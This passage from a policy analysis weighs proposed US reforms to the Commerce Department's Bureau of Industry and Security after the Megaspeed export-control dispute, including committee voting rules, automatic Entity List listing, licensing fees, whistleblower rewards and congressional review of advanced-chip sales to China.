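In the first stage of a license dispute, the Commerce official who chairs the Operating Committee usually decides alone, and Defense, State and Energy can only try to persuade that official. Congress could require a majority vote at that stage, as it already has for emerging technologies. Defense would then need two other departments to stop a doubtful sale, as it does now on appeal, but the law could treat a tie as a refusal instead of letting it favor Commerce. This would weaken any bias Commerce has toward approval, but it would not affect applications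 that the Under Secretary holds after everyone has agreed.

Other departments already have binding votes on the Entity List, and Megaspeed still went unlisted. The Blackburn-Kelly bill would speed up proposals to add, remove or change entries, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). Neither that bill nor the Ricketts bill would help much if Commerce could miss a deadline without consequences.

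Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Lutnick stalled action Trump had already approved. If so, a committee vote would hardly have made him act faster. A stronger law would let a listing take effect automatically, say 45 days after any department proposes it, unless the committee votes against it or the President stops it in writing. Commerce could then no longer block a listing by delaying, though it could still argue against it.

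Automatic listing would also create a new risk that a department could list companies on thin evidence, and a company needs every department's agreement to get off the list. It would not get the more than 100 companies listed that the government reportedly left off to protect the truce with China, because the President could stop those listings.

### Money and fees

Both committees' 2027 bills include money that doesn't expire. That money would give BIS more time to hire and remove its officials' reason for not planning beyond the next budget. It wouldn't reduce the backlog awaiting Kessler, and Congress could still cut the annual part of the budget.

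Fees could make the bureau less dependent on Congress, but Congress would first have to amend ECRA, which forbids charging for license applications. The fee would also have to rise with the value of the sale. A flat fee that covered the $215 million increase the White House wants would come to about $7,000 for each of the 30,500 applications of 2025, which a small exporter of rifle scopes couldn't pay.

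A fee on chip sales could easily raise the money. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD chips to Chinese-linked companies by May 11, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. If each chip cost $25,000, the sales would total about $22 billion, and a 1 percent fee would raise about $220 million.

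But the bureau would then depend on approving the sales it is supposed to scrutinize. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has already called the government's 25 percent charge on such chips "a perverse financial incentive to approve exports," according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action*. On the same assumptions, that charge would raise $5.5 billion if all the chips shipped. Because BIS doesn't keep the money, her argument applies more to the Secretary than to the licensing staff.

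The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies for reviews and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. Biber cites the FDA as an agency with conflicting goals, because it must approve drugs quickly and also make sure they are safe. Speed is easier to measure than safety. His theory predicts that if exporters paid BIS for faster licenses, officers would meet the deadlines but read the files less carefully.

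### Rewards for informers

The Rounds-Warner bill would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects, similar to the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for tips about financial fraud. BIS can already pay for information, but a guaranteed share would give an employee a much better reason to risk a career. The reward on the $252.5 million Applied Materials penalty would be between $25 million and $76 million.

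This proposal addresses the bureau's weakest point, finding violations. The people who filled a storage unit with dummy servers knew more about the scheme than any officer could learn in a morning's visit. Informers also cost little, because BIS pays them only after it collects a penalty. But BIS would still have to investigate the tips, and if it received more than its agents could handle, it could fail to pursue good ones.

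The reward would work best at large companies that can pay fines. Hsu's company near Houston had almost no money, so an informer there could have earned a worthwhile reward only if the bill also counted seized chips and forfeited payments toward it. Employees in Malaysia or Singapore would also want to know whether American law could protect them from a local employer.

None of these proposals would help if the leadership doesn't want to pursue a case. If the former officials who spoke to CBS News are right, rewards would only add evidence to cases that nobody pursues. An informer promised a share of the penalty would at least have a reason to complain to Congress.

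### Congressional review of chip sales

The Mast bill borrows from the law on arms sales. BIS would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and a few other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale.

The workload would be small, because the 879,868 approved chips came from only 21 license applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, nearly a third. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

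The public saw these figures six months after the period they cover. BIS said they showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress." Under the bill, lawmakers would learn of each sale while they could still object. If Defense opposed the licenses for the four companies, the bill would also have given its officials a chance to be heard outside the closed committees.

But Congress would seldom be able to stop a sale. The 1980 vote on India's fuel was held under a law that let Congress block an export without the President's signature. The Supreme Court struck down such provisions in 1983, so a resolution now needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate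 failed to override him.

The review would also miss diverted chips. When Megaspeed bought chips for Southeast Asia, most of the sales needed no license, so Congress would have received no notice. The bill also covers only approvals, so it would not help a company that has waited a year for a license decision.

Bessent said on November 20 that sales of older chips to China needed no further restrictions. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s there despite the approvals, so a review law might have few sales to review unless shipments resume.

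### After the Megaspeed dispute

The government's main response so far is the November 2026 rule on remote access, which closes a gap in BIS's controls but doesn't resolve the dispute over who has authority over BIS. BIS credited Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, but it leaves most of the later decisions to Commerce. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that it gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce must consult other officials before adding countries to the license requirement but doesn't need their consent.

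Asked about legislation on November 13, Bessent said, "We have all the authorities that we need," in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. BIS listed Megaspeed ten days later without any new law, which supports his view. But it did so after one cabinet secretary had complained about another on television, and a case involving a small server dealer in Penang won't get that kind of attention.

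Lawmakers of both parties disagree with him. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that a growing consensus in Congress favored new restrictions. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, want Congress to have more say over major export decisions. Ricketts welcomed the Megaspeed listing but said Commerce must still explain the delay, according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

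Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who is retiring, expects the new Congress to tighten controls with support from both parties, according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, promised tighter controls only if the government confirms that the most advanced chips reached China. These statements mostly concern which chips China may have, and the same bureau would still have to enforce any stricter rule. Any bill in the table that Congress hasn't passed when the current session ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
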